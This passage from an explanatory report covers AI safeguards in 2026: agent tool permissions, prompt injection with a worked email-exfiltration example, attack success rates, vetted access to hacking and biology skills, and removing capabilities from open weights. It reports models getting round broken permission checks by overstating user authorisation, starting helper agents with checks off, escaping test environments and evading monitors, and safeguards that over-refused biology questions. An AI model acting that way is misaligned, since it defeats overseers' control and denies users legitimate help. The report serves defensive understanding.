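Meta then removed the code in an update on 5 June, within two days of the report. EFF, a digital rights group that had examined the app and confirmed WIRED's findings, found that the recognition models, the database and the alerts were gone. Meta denied that the timing was related to the report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Removing the code is a stronger safeguard than switching it off, because nobody can activate parts that are no longer on the phone. But Meta can restore them in another update, and according to EFF,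 the company would not tell WIRED whether it planned to.

Kimery (2026), in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*, reported that by October regulators in several countries had moved from warnings about camera glasses to investigations and restrictions. At the end of that month, Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey accused Meta of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave the company until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

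The narrower version of Name Tag, limited to the wearer's own connections, would give blind wearers much of sighted people's ability to recognise people they know. It would still raise the problem of consent, because the glasses have to scan strangers' faces to find a friend in a crowd. The software can't tell a friend from a stranger until it has compared the face with the database. A careful design could delete strangers' faceprints immediately, but the code Meta shipped kept unrecognised faces on the phone.

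## Limiting the tools and actions an agent may use

Meta used a switch in ordinary software to hold back face recognition on its glasses, and developers can withhold tools from AI agents in much the same way. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, taking actions such as searching the web, opening files or sending email. A bad answer from a chatbot without tools usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can cause harm directly, for example by sending the wrong email.

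### How a model calls a tool

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague. The software around the model has already given it a list of tools that describes each tool and the details it requires. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names the email tool and supplies the recipient, subject and message. The software reads the request and sends the email. It then adds the result, such as a confirmation or an error, to the text the model is working from, and the model writes its next step.

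When an agent sends email, the model only writes a request, and separate software contacts the mail server. That software can check each request against the user's permissions and refuse to run it, whatever the model wrote. It also has to reject requests for tools left off the model's list, because the model could still write such requests.

Telling a model not to use a tool is much weaker than withholding the tool. An agent without access to a bank account cannot transfer money from it, but a model may not follow an instruction, which is only more text alongside the user's request and everything the agent has read. A model trained to refuse a task may also still do it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that could operate a web browser and run commands on its own computer. OpenAI trained it to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, and it refused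 89% of them in tests, compared with 98% for an earlier OpenAI agent.

Meta uses software to restrict what Muse, the personal agent it released in September 2026, can do. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user's Muse has its own computer in Meta's cloud, divided into two parts. Muse works in one part, and the other holds the user's real login details and the safety software, including Sentinel, a program that handles every interaction with the outside world. Muse can't override Sentinel, and even administrator rights in its own part don't give it administrator rights over the rest of the computer. Meta designed the system assuming that an attacker may already be influencing the agent.

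This kind of gate is easiest to build around a narrow tool, such as an email tool, because software can readily recognise a request to use it. A browser is harder to control because one click may open a menu and the next may send a payment, and the software has to work out from the page what each click will do.

### Prompt injection

Anyone whose writing an agent reads can attempt prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in material such as a web page, an email or a shared document. OpenAI says the attacker targets the agent working inside the browser, whereas older attacks on web users tricked the person or exploited a flaw in the browser. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is normally the one attacking the safeguards.

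The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one body of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes this as a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models. A model that resists hostile instructions in the chat may still follow hidden ones. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found a low failure rate for attacks typed into the chat but a higher one for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

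### Which permission stops a leak

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Sam Altman warned users against giving it broad access to their email and telling it to do whatever was needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

Suppose an agent can read the user's email, open private files and send messages. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden text that tells the agent to find the user's tax return and send it to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software fetches the messages and passes the hidden text to the model. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it requests the tax return and, once the software has opened the file, writes an email containing it for the software to send. The software carries out each step because the user has allowed the agent to read email, open private files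 and send messages.

| Permission removed | Can the tax return leak? | Can other emails leak? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | No, the attacker's text never reaches the model | No | The agent's main job |
| Opening private files | No | Yes | Answers that draw on those files |
| Sending messages | No, if the agent has no other way to send data out | No, on the same condition | Automatic replies |

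Removing the permission to send is the best choice here. The user still gets summaries and draft replies, and only has to press the send button. Removing access to files might protect a tax return, but the attacker could still ask for the contents of the inbox, which is also private.

A restriction on sending messages has to cover every channel through which data can leave the system. For example, an agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web address, and the address itself can carry private data to whoever runs the site. OpenAI has built a separate protection against leaks through links.

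Meta's rule generalises the example. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or paying a bill. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should run only if a person approves its actions or the developer has some other reliable check. Meta credits two earlier ideas, a similar rule for the Chromium browser project and programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

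The email agent has all three properties, so the rule correctly flags it. Under the rule, removing file access fails because the agent keeps property B as long as it can read the inbox. Meta suggests a fix for each property of a similar email agent. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, run without real private data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Trusting certain senders is probably the least reliable fix, because an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account and a trusted sender can forward a hostile message without noticing.

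The rule has limits, most of which Meta acknowledges. An agent with only properties A and B can still be tricked into writing a false summary, which might lead the user to do something harmful. The rule also isn't designed to prevent ordinary mistakes. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent built with the OpenClaw software access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Axios describes such deletions as inadvertent, so an agent can do such damage without any attacker. Restricting permissions helps here too, because it can prevent the agent from changing or deleting files.

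### What OpenAI withheld from ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without memory, the feature that carries information over from earlier conversations. An attacker could have used a prompt injection to make the agent look up what ChatGPT remembered about the user and send it to them. OpenAI was more worried than at earlier launches because this agent could use more tools at once. Leaving out memory gave an attacker less to steal. It also kept sessions separate, which Meta's rule depends on, because an agent with lasting memory could read a hostile instruction in one session and open private files in the next.

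When the agent accessed the internet through commands, it could only download images, certain datasets such as official government statistics, and related information. OpenAI said it might revisit both restrictions but did not say what would have to change first.

The browser had looser limits, since an agent that can't visit ordinary websites is of little use. OpenAI's software blocked some sites associated with harmful or illegal activities that its policies prohibit. This mainly stops users from misusing the agent and does little against prompt injection, because attackers can post instructions on any respectable site that accepts comments or reviews.

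OpenAI added Watch Mode for sensitive sites, such as email or a bank. Once the agent was logged in, Watch Mode paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user had to supervise the agent, which removed much of the convenience of having one.

OpenAI also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. It asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have, and OpenAI believes the true figure is higher because the test wrongly counted some cases as failures. For the most serious actions, it asked in 100% of cases involving financial transactions or changes to who can open a document, and in 99.9% of cases involving high-stakes messages.

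These confirmations depend on the model choosing to ask, although to the user they look like a permission check. OpenAI reported the figures for confirmations as a safeguard against the agent's own mistakes, and a prompt injection that takes control of the model might also stop it from asking. Watch Mode is less vulnerable to this because the software pauses the agent, although it still has to recognise that a site is sensitive.

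### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI gave organisations a setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes most of ChatGPT's outward channels at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as protection for a small number of people likely to attract skilled attackers, such as executives and security teams. In June OpenAI added it as an option in the security settings of personal accounts.

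Lockdown Mode turns off or limits live web access, images in responses, Deep Research (which writes long reports from online sources), Agent Mode, live connections to other apps, file downloads, and network access for code that users write in ChatGPT. Users can still browse, but only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. This blocks the web-address route in the email example, because no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's site never receives the address.

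In terms of Meta's rule, Lockdown Mode mostly removes property C. Hostile text in a stored web page can still reach the model and distort its answer, but an attacker has far fewer ways to get private data out. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that the software blocks a restricted feature every time and doesn't rely on a model to spot an attack. OpenAI disabled a feature entirely where it couldn't give such a strong guarantee.

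An organisation's administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within those apps, remain available in Lockdown Mode. This is sensible for a company whose staff can't work without a particular app, but each app that can send or publish something may reopen a route for leaks.

OpenAI doesn't think most people need Lockdown Mode. For those who don't use it, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as internet access for its coding assistant Codex. The label informs users but doesn't block the feature, so they can decide whether to use it. OpenAI plans to remove each label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

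### Defaults in the personal agents of 2026

Muse and OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are meant to keep working when the user is away. They need memory, access to private accounts and the ability to act, so they generally have all three properties in Meta's rule. In one of Meta's (2026) examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions and sends them dinner party invitations.

Neither company could reasonably expect a user to watch such an agent all day. They moved most of the checking into separate software instead:

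| Product | What it may do by default | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Browse, with supervision on sensitive sites | Purchases, emails and similar actions |
| Muse, September 2026 | Lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised | More sensitive actions |
| Dots, December 2026 | Work in a site it has signed in to, within the user's rules | Signing in with a saved login |
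| OpenAI's workspace agents | Read the data its apps and settings allow | Actions that write or change data |

When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Axios reports that users can give Muse read-only access to a service and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. A user could therefore let Muse read a calendar indefinitely but make only one booking.

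Meta's 2025 rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a reliable check replaces the human. Sentinel is Meta's attempt at such a check, and the main question about Muse is whether Sentinel is reliable enough. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions, and a model can be fooled. Running Sentinel separately protects it from tampering by Muse, but a request that looks harmless may still fool it. Meta doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and it offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

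OpenAI gives each ChatGPT dot its own computer, lets users set Custom Rules, and runs a separate check before a dot acts (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, OpenAI, 2026). Since 2 December, a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. OpenAI says the model never sees the password if the login comes from the password manager 1Password.

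Hiding the password from the model is useful because an attacker can't trick the model into revealing something it was never given. But a dot that is already signed in can do damage without the password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells companies that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. After the login, the dot's safety depends on the user's rules and the separate check.

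OpenAI's workspace agents, which it offers to organisations, have a stricter default. The *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that write data require human approval unless the agent's author changes the setting. This is close to the best fix in the email example, but an author who finds the approval requests annoying can turn them off.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers' figures mostly measure how well the model resists an attack when it has the chance to cause harm, not how often an attack succeeds after the permission software has done its work. The results have improved enormously:

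| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Leaking data already in the conversation, in a browser | 22% |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Fetching private data and leaking it, in a browser | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, without added safeguards | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
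| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% (129 scenarios) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructions hidden in outside content | 0.21% |

The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview results come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, and the Opus 5 result from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. Results for the two Claude models given the same computer test differ by a factor of about 40. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance on OpenAI's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts successful attacks by a factor of 18.

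When attacks succeed this rarely, developers may no longer need to withhold tools. If one attack in 500 succeeds, a user may prefer an agent that can send email to a safer one that can't.

The case for keeping the restrictions is that attackers can try repeatedly, as they can with image filters. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give an attacker about a 19% chance of at least one success. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even the lack of successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Real attackers will also look for methods the developers didn't test. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

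By contrast, if the software denies the email agent permission to send anything, every attempted leak by email fails, however persuasive the hidden text is. OpenAI gives no attack rate for Lockdown Mode, but one is hardly necessary for a channel that is completely closed. A measured rate would be more useful for the channels that stay open, and for Sentinel and the similar check on dots, which have to tell good requests from bad ones.

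The newest models make it reasonable to give an agent more freedom to take actions that matter little or that the user can undo, but not yet to let an unsupervised agent both read strangers' messages and access a person's bank account.

### Lost features and approval fatigue

Each restriction takes something useful away from everyone who has it, including the great majority whom nobody is attacking. Someone in Lockdown Mode can't ask ChatGPT for this morning's news or have it book a train, and users of ChatGPT agent in 2025 had to repeat facts that ordinary ChatGPT would have remembered.

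Asking the user to approve actions avoids some of the loss, but it takes their attention. Microsoft found after a year of running an agent that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still operating the system "one click at a time". The company reserves human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

Frequent requests can also make approval a weaker safeguard. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. They could then approve an attacker's harmful request along with dozens of routine ones. Muse therefore asks for approval of sensitive actions and lets authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed.

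This is probably the right approach, but it depends heavily on how actions are sorted into sensitive and routine. Sending a message with an attached file to a new address should trigger an approval request, even if the user lets the agent answer mail. The request should also show the address and the file, because a user who sees only "Send email?" has no way to notice an attack.

### Faults in the permission software

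A gate outside the model can still have bugs. On 21 September 2026, less than two weeks after the launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on a user's Mac could capture the token, similar to a temporary password, that controlled the agent. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.

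The attacker needed some access to the Mac first, so this flaw was much less serious than one anyone could exploit by sending an email. But the attacker did not have to fool the model. An attacker with the token can give the agent orders as if they were its owner, and the more the owner has allowed the agent to do, the more the attacker gains.

Models can also get past faulty checks while trying to finish a task. A review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. A check that the model can turn off for its helpers isn't really independent of the model. In several incidents during 2026, agents also escaped the test environments meant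 to contain them.

OpenAI responded to its own incident with stricter isolation and with monitoring of all tool use by Astra, inside the company and for customers. Monitoring can catch harmful actions that the permissions allow, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. A permission check has the advantage that it acts on the request and doesn't need to interpret the model's reasoning. If the check itself fails, it has to refuse the action, because otherwise a single bug gives the agent the tool that the developer meant to withhold.

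## Reserving hacking and biology skills for vetted users

A developer can stop an agent from sending email by removing its email tool, but hacking and biology skills don't depend on a separate tool that can be removed. The model applies them by writing ordinary text and code, through the same chat box that people use for harmless work.

### Attackers and defenders ask for the same help

Withholding a skill is harder than withholding speech or images because it requires assessing what the text means and what someone could do with it, not just what kind of output the model is about to produce.

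Suppose a user gives a model the code of a web server and asks whether a stranger could take control of the machine. The user might be a defender who wants to fix the flaw or an attacker who wants to break in. A defender may even need a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove the danger is real and check that the repair works. The two requests can be worded identically, in which case even a perfect classifier could not tell them apart without information about who is asking and who owns the server.

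Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how genetic changes in a set of unpublished candidates would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained it for this task, yet Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. That ability could speed up work on gene therapy but also help someone design a dangerous virus.

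Anthropic blocks two categories of hacking work, according to Cycode, a security company that has joined Anthropic's access programme. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but will lift that block for customers with a legitimate defensive purpose.

### DeepMind's permission check

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a way to serve both approved users and the general public with one model. The model is widely available, and a permission check applies only when a request involves a dual-use skill. Anyone can get a poem or a spreadsheet formula without being checked, but a user who asks for an exploit gets help only if the developer has approved them for that kind of work.

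Vetting users makes the classifier's task easier. The classifier has to recognise that a request is about exploiting software, which is often clear from the text, while the vetting process deals with whether the person can be trusted. However, a request the classifier fails to recognise never reaches the permission check. Developers therefore have good reason to define the restricted area broadly, which means it includes some harmless work.

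Shah and colleagues would restrict uses as well as users, and could tighten access for anyone who often sets off the monitoring. They considered removing the dangerous skill from the model. This would be ideal in principle, but they say it "has so far remained elusive technically". To test the arrangement, they would give a red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a tester.

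### How Fable and Mythos differ

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos products come close to this scheme. In April 2026 the company gave its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to some cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. It said then that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, Axios reported. On 9 June it opened Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing group.

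Besides sharing their weights, Fable and Mythos had the same price at launch. Anthropic planned a further version for biologists, so there were really three sets of permissions for one model:

| | General users | Cyber defenders | Selected biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Hacking safeguards | On | Lifted | On |
| Biology and chemistry safeguards | On | On | Lifted |
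| Who is eligible | Everyone | Glasswing partners | A small number of researchers from life science organisations |

Anthropic's launch announcement calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, which shows that the names have little to do with the model itself. Separating the hacking and biology permissions is sensible because a company that repairs banking software doesn't need help with biological viruses, and if a criminal gets into its account, the biology safeguards still apply.

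Anthropic soon suspended both products after a jailbreak prompted the United States government to impose export controls. The products returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

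Anthropic has since widened eligibility. When it released version 5.1 in September, only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With version 5.2 in November, it invited organisations to apply through separate programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

### From a blocked request to approved access

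When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said it tells users every time this happens, although TechSpot described the switch as silent. A scientist who does not know about the switch may draw the wrong conclusion from a poor answer.

OpenAI's system can block a hacking request, slow it down or pass it to a fallback model, and the main model may also decline it. A security professional who keeps running into these limits can apply to OpenAI's access programme, now called Daybreak. OpenAI started the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more access levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

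Individual applicants need a paid plan and have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies instead fill in an OpenAI application form with details of the organisation, its main contact and how it plans to use the access, and the answers become part of its contract. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

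Approval comes in two main levels, Blue and Red:

| Approval | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Approval loosens the safeguards on only some of what a customer does. An organisation that uses the API has to turn Daybreak on for a particular project, and its software then has to include a Daybreak setting in each request. Without that setting, the standard safeguards apply. A bank can therefore reduce refusals for its security team without loosening the safeguards on its public chatbot. Approved users still get some refusals, for example when a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous.

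Anthropic's cyber programme works similarly. Customers apply through a verification portal, and those who use Claude through another company's cloud must first link their cloud account. People on free plans can't join. Until October 2026, the programme had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It now has three levels and includes Mythos.

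Both companies can keep checking customers after approving them. Anthropic stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' platforms. It says that it does not train new models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. The records help Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests that may each look harmless, and find requests it blocked by mistake. Customers lose some privacy, which a security firm handling a client's unfixed security flaws may find hard to accept.

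OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval for Daybreak if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying security key. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and chats, but they must verify their identity again to regain access to Daybreak, and OpenAI may refuse.

### What the safeguards block

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. The safeguards therefore had little effect on most users, who got far more of the model than they would have if Anthropic had withheld it entirely.

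However, the average doesn't show which users were blocked. If one user in 25 worked in biology and triggered the safeguards in every session, the overall rate would still be only 4% (assuming that everyone used Fable equally often). Something like this probably happened, because Anthropic had set Fable to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were broader than it would like, but that it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

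The blogger Cremieux objected in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that rules like these would stop people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and could hold back new therapies. Researchers stood to lose help with drug design. Anthropic's own protein designers sped up parts of that work about tenfold with Mythos 5, and nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates.

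Anthropic partly addressed the complaint with an update in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, and that users could expect far fewer of them when asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology. If the update let through nothing dangerous, at least 85% of the earlier handovers had been unnecessary, which is a high error rate for a safeguard that had been running for two months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Researchers in those fields are the most likely to need vetted access.

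The published figures for hacking mostly measure how well the safeguards stop attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade them. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Neither test measured how much of defenders' legitimate work the classifiers block.

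### Why Anthropic paused general release

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which is the delay in Johnson's title.

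The pause follows from how Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos. Fable has Mythos's hacking and biology skills as latent capabilities, and Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to keep the public from using them. Each request the classifiers miss is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Classifiers that were good enough for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, may therefore not be good enough for its successor, even if they miss no more requests.

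Anthropic could make the existing classifiers stricter, but that would bring back the mistaken blocks it spent the summer removing. Catching more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones requires better classifiers, which take time to build.

Anthropic has not said what standard the classifiers have to meet. Still, its explanation is fairly convincing, because it named the part that fell short and delayed some launches to fix it. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic could in principle still give a new model to vetted customers. But the company was also worried about its own use of such models, and it limited its staff's use of one while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

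### Is the defenders' head start worth it?

Vetted access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Axios reported that in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw. Many organisations take much longer to install a fix, so attackers with the same tool could do a great deal of damage in the meantime. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable reached the public, and they have had fewer restrictions than the public since.

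The argument for vetted access is stronger for hacking than for biology. When a defender repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who never had access to the model. Shah and colleagues count such rapid repair as a safeguard in its own right, because it still helps if attackers later gain the skill. Human vulnerability to a new virus can't be repaired as quickly, so vetted access to biology skills is mainly a way to let useful research continue while safeguards stay on for the public.

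Any head start also ends when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Developers of downloadable models can't vet their users, so they can limit the skill only by weakening the model itself, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Critics can fairly object that companies with strong security teams tend to get access first. Participants in OpenAI's programme include US Bank and the security company Zscaler, while much of the software that everyone depends on comes from small groups of volunteers. Both developers have done something about this. OpenAI accepts individuals at the Blue level, though Blue does not reduce refusals on Astra. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that repair open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits help pay for using a model, but a volunteer may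 still lack the time to check and fix everything the model finds.

The developers also decide who counts as a defender, and they may be choosing among their own customers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give this power to regulators or an independent body, which would have less reason to favour big customers. They propose three tiers of access, with more checks on users as the risk rises and full logging at the top. But a single high risk is enough to place a system in the top tier, which would probably close Fable to the general public. Anthropic's approach is much better on this point, because it restricts the dangerous skills and leaves the rest of the model available.

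An identity check can't show what a user intends to do. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, but the model usually can't confirm either. The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and asked those users to apply again. It has not said how many people were affected or whether any of them misused the access.

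Fast approval makes vetting harder. Claude blocked the security researcher behind the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher's access by the afternoon. That is excellent for an independent researcher, and it is good evidence against the charge that only large firms can get access. But a company can't learn much about a stranger in a few hours. The best answer is to check users more thoroughly for more dangerous skills, as both programmes now do with their levels, so that a quick approval unlocks only the less dangerous ones.

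**Stolen accounts.** An attacker who can't pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has, so OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key. The key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. A credential stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. A criminal who tricks a user into giving away a password still couldn't sign in without the key.

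Software that uses the API signs in with a different kind of credential, a string of characters that people can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from an approved list of internet addresses, which makes a stolen string much less useful. Neither measure helps if the attacker already controls the approved user's computer or is the approved user. The developer then has to detect the misuse from the requests themselves, which may look just like the defensive work it approved.

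## Removing a capability from downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot search users' requests for signs of misuse or suspend their accounts, as a company that hosts its model can. The capability itself must therefore be missing from the weights, or at least hard to restore.

Developers have tried suppressing a model's output, withholding a component, and leaving material out of the training data. Some of these methods take far more work to undo than others.

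### Acting after release

In August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that can copy a voice from a sample. In early September, Microsoft took the code offline because it had found people using the model in ways it had not intended. By then, others had copied the code and weights, and their copies stayed online, so the people misusing the model could keep using it.

The withdrawal probably put off some casual users, who would have had to find an unofficial copy and trust it. But it most hindered researchers who respected Microsoft's wishes. When the company released a smaller VibeVoice model that December, it limited the choice of voices before release. It supplied ready-made voices and asked anyone who wanted a different one to get in touch.

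### Why fine-tuning undoes a refusal

Many open-weight chat models are trained to refuse some requests. This training remains in the downloaded model, but fine-tuning can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning as one way to remove safeguards from downloaded models, along with deleting the code that blocks harmful uses.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; a different O'Brien from the one who wrote *Deployment corrections*) quotes earlier research that calls the change a "wrapper" over capabilities that stay largely the same. A model can learn to refuse requests in a short course of training and lose that behavior in another.

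Researchers have tried to build refusals and similar safeguards that survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing ones consistently failed within several hundred training steps (updates to the weights). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two defences designed specifically against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, remain brittle. Developers who sell fine-tuning of their hosted models face a related problem, but they can inspect the training data.

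Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the motive to remove its safeguards, but one capable person can do so and publish the altered model for everyone else.

### Chameleon's suppressed image output

Meta's Chameleon treats text and pictures as a single stream of tokens, the small units that a language model processes and generates. It represents each picture as 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens. To generate a picture, the model predicts these tokens one after another, as it does with words, and a decoder turns the image tokens into pixels. The network's last layer, the output head, scores every possible next token.

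Meta published two sizes of Chameleon in June 2024 under a research-only licence. Both accepted images but returned only text. Accounts conflict on how Meta prevented image output. Meta (2024) announced that it was "not releasing the Chameleon image generation model", which suggests that the weights needed to generate images were absent. Other accounts describe a complete model with its image output disabled.

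The following month, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), who were outside Meta, released Anole, a version of Chameleon that could generate images. Their paper, *ANOLE*, settles most of the conflict. They left nearly all of Chameleon's weights as Meta had published them and retrained only the part of the output head that scores image tokens. That part has fewer than 40 million parameters, under 0.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model. (Chameleon has 8,192 image tokens, and the model uses 4,096 numbers to score each, which makes about 33.6 million.) The retraining used 5,859 pictures and took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors.

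So Meta's files still contained the rest of the network, which worked and held what Chameleon had learned about how things look. Meta may have removed or altered weights in the final layer, but the model kept its ability to generate images. Anole was trained on a few thousand pictures from an art collection, yet it also made realistic pictures of coffee and ice cream, which it could hardly have learned from those artworks. "Output disabled" is therefore the better description of the model Meta released, in which image generation was a latent capability.

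Restoring it took eight processors half an hour, which would cost about $12 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. It is less clear how much quality came back, because Chern and colleagues judged Anole only by looking at examples. They called the results high-quality but did not score the model against a benchmark or the version Meta kept. Anole was at least good enough to serve as the base model for *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025).

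Meta had given the published models safety training, but Chern and colleagues warn that they did not train Anole's image output to be safe. Withholding the feature therefore led within weeks to a public version without the safeguards Meta might have added.

### Voice models without an encoder

A developer can make a removed capability harder to restore by leaving out a component that has its own learned weights. In 2026, the French AI company Mistral released its speech model Voxtral TTS with preset voices but without the encoder that turns a recording into a voice.

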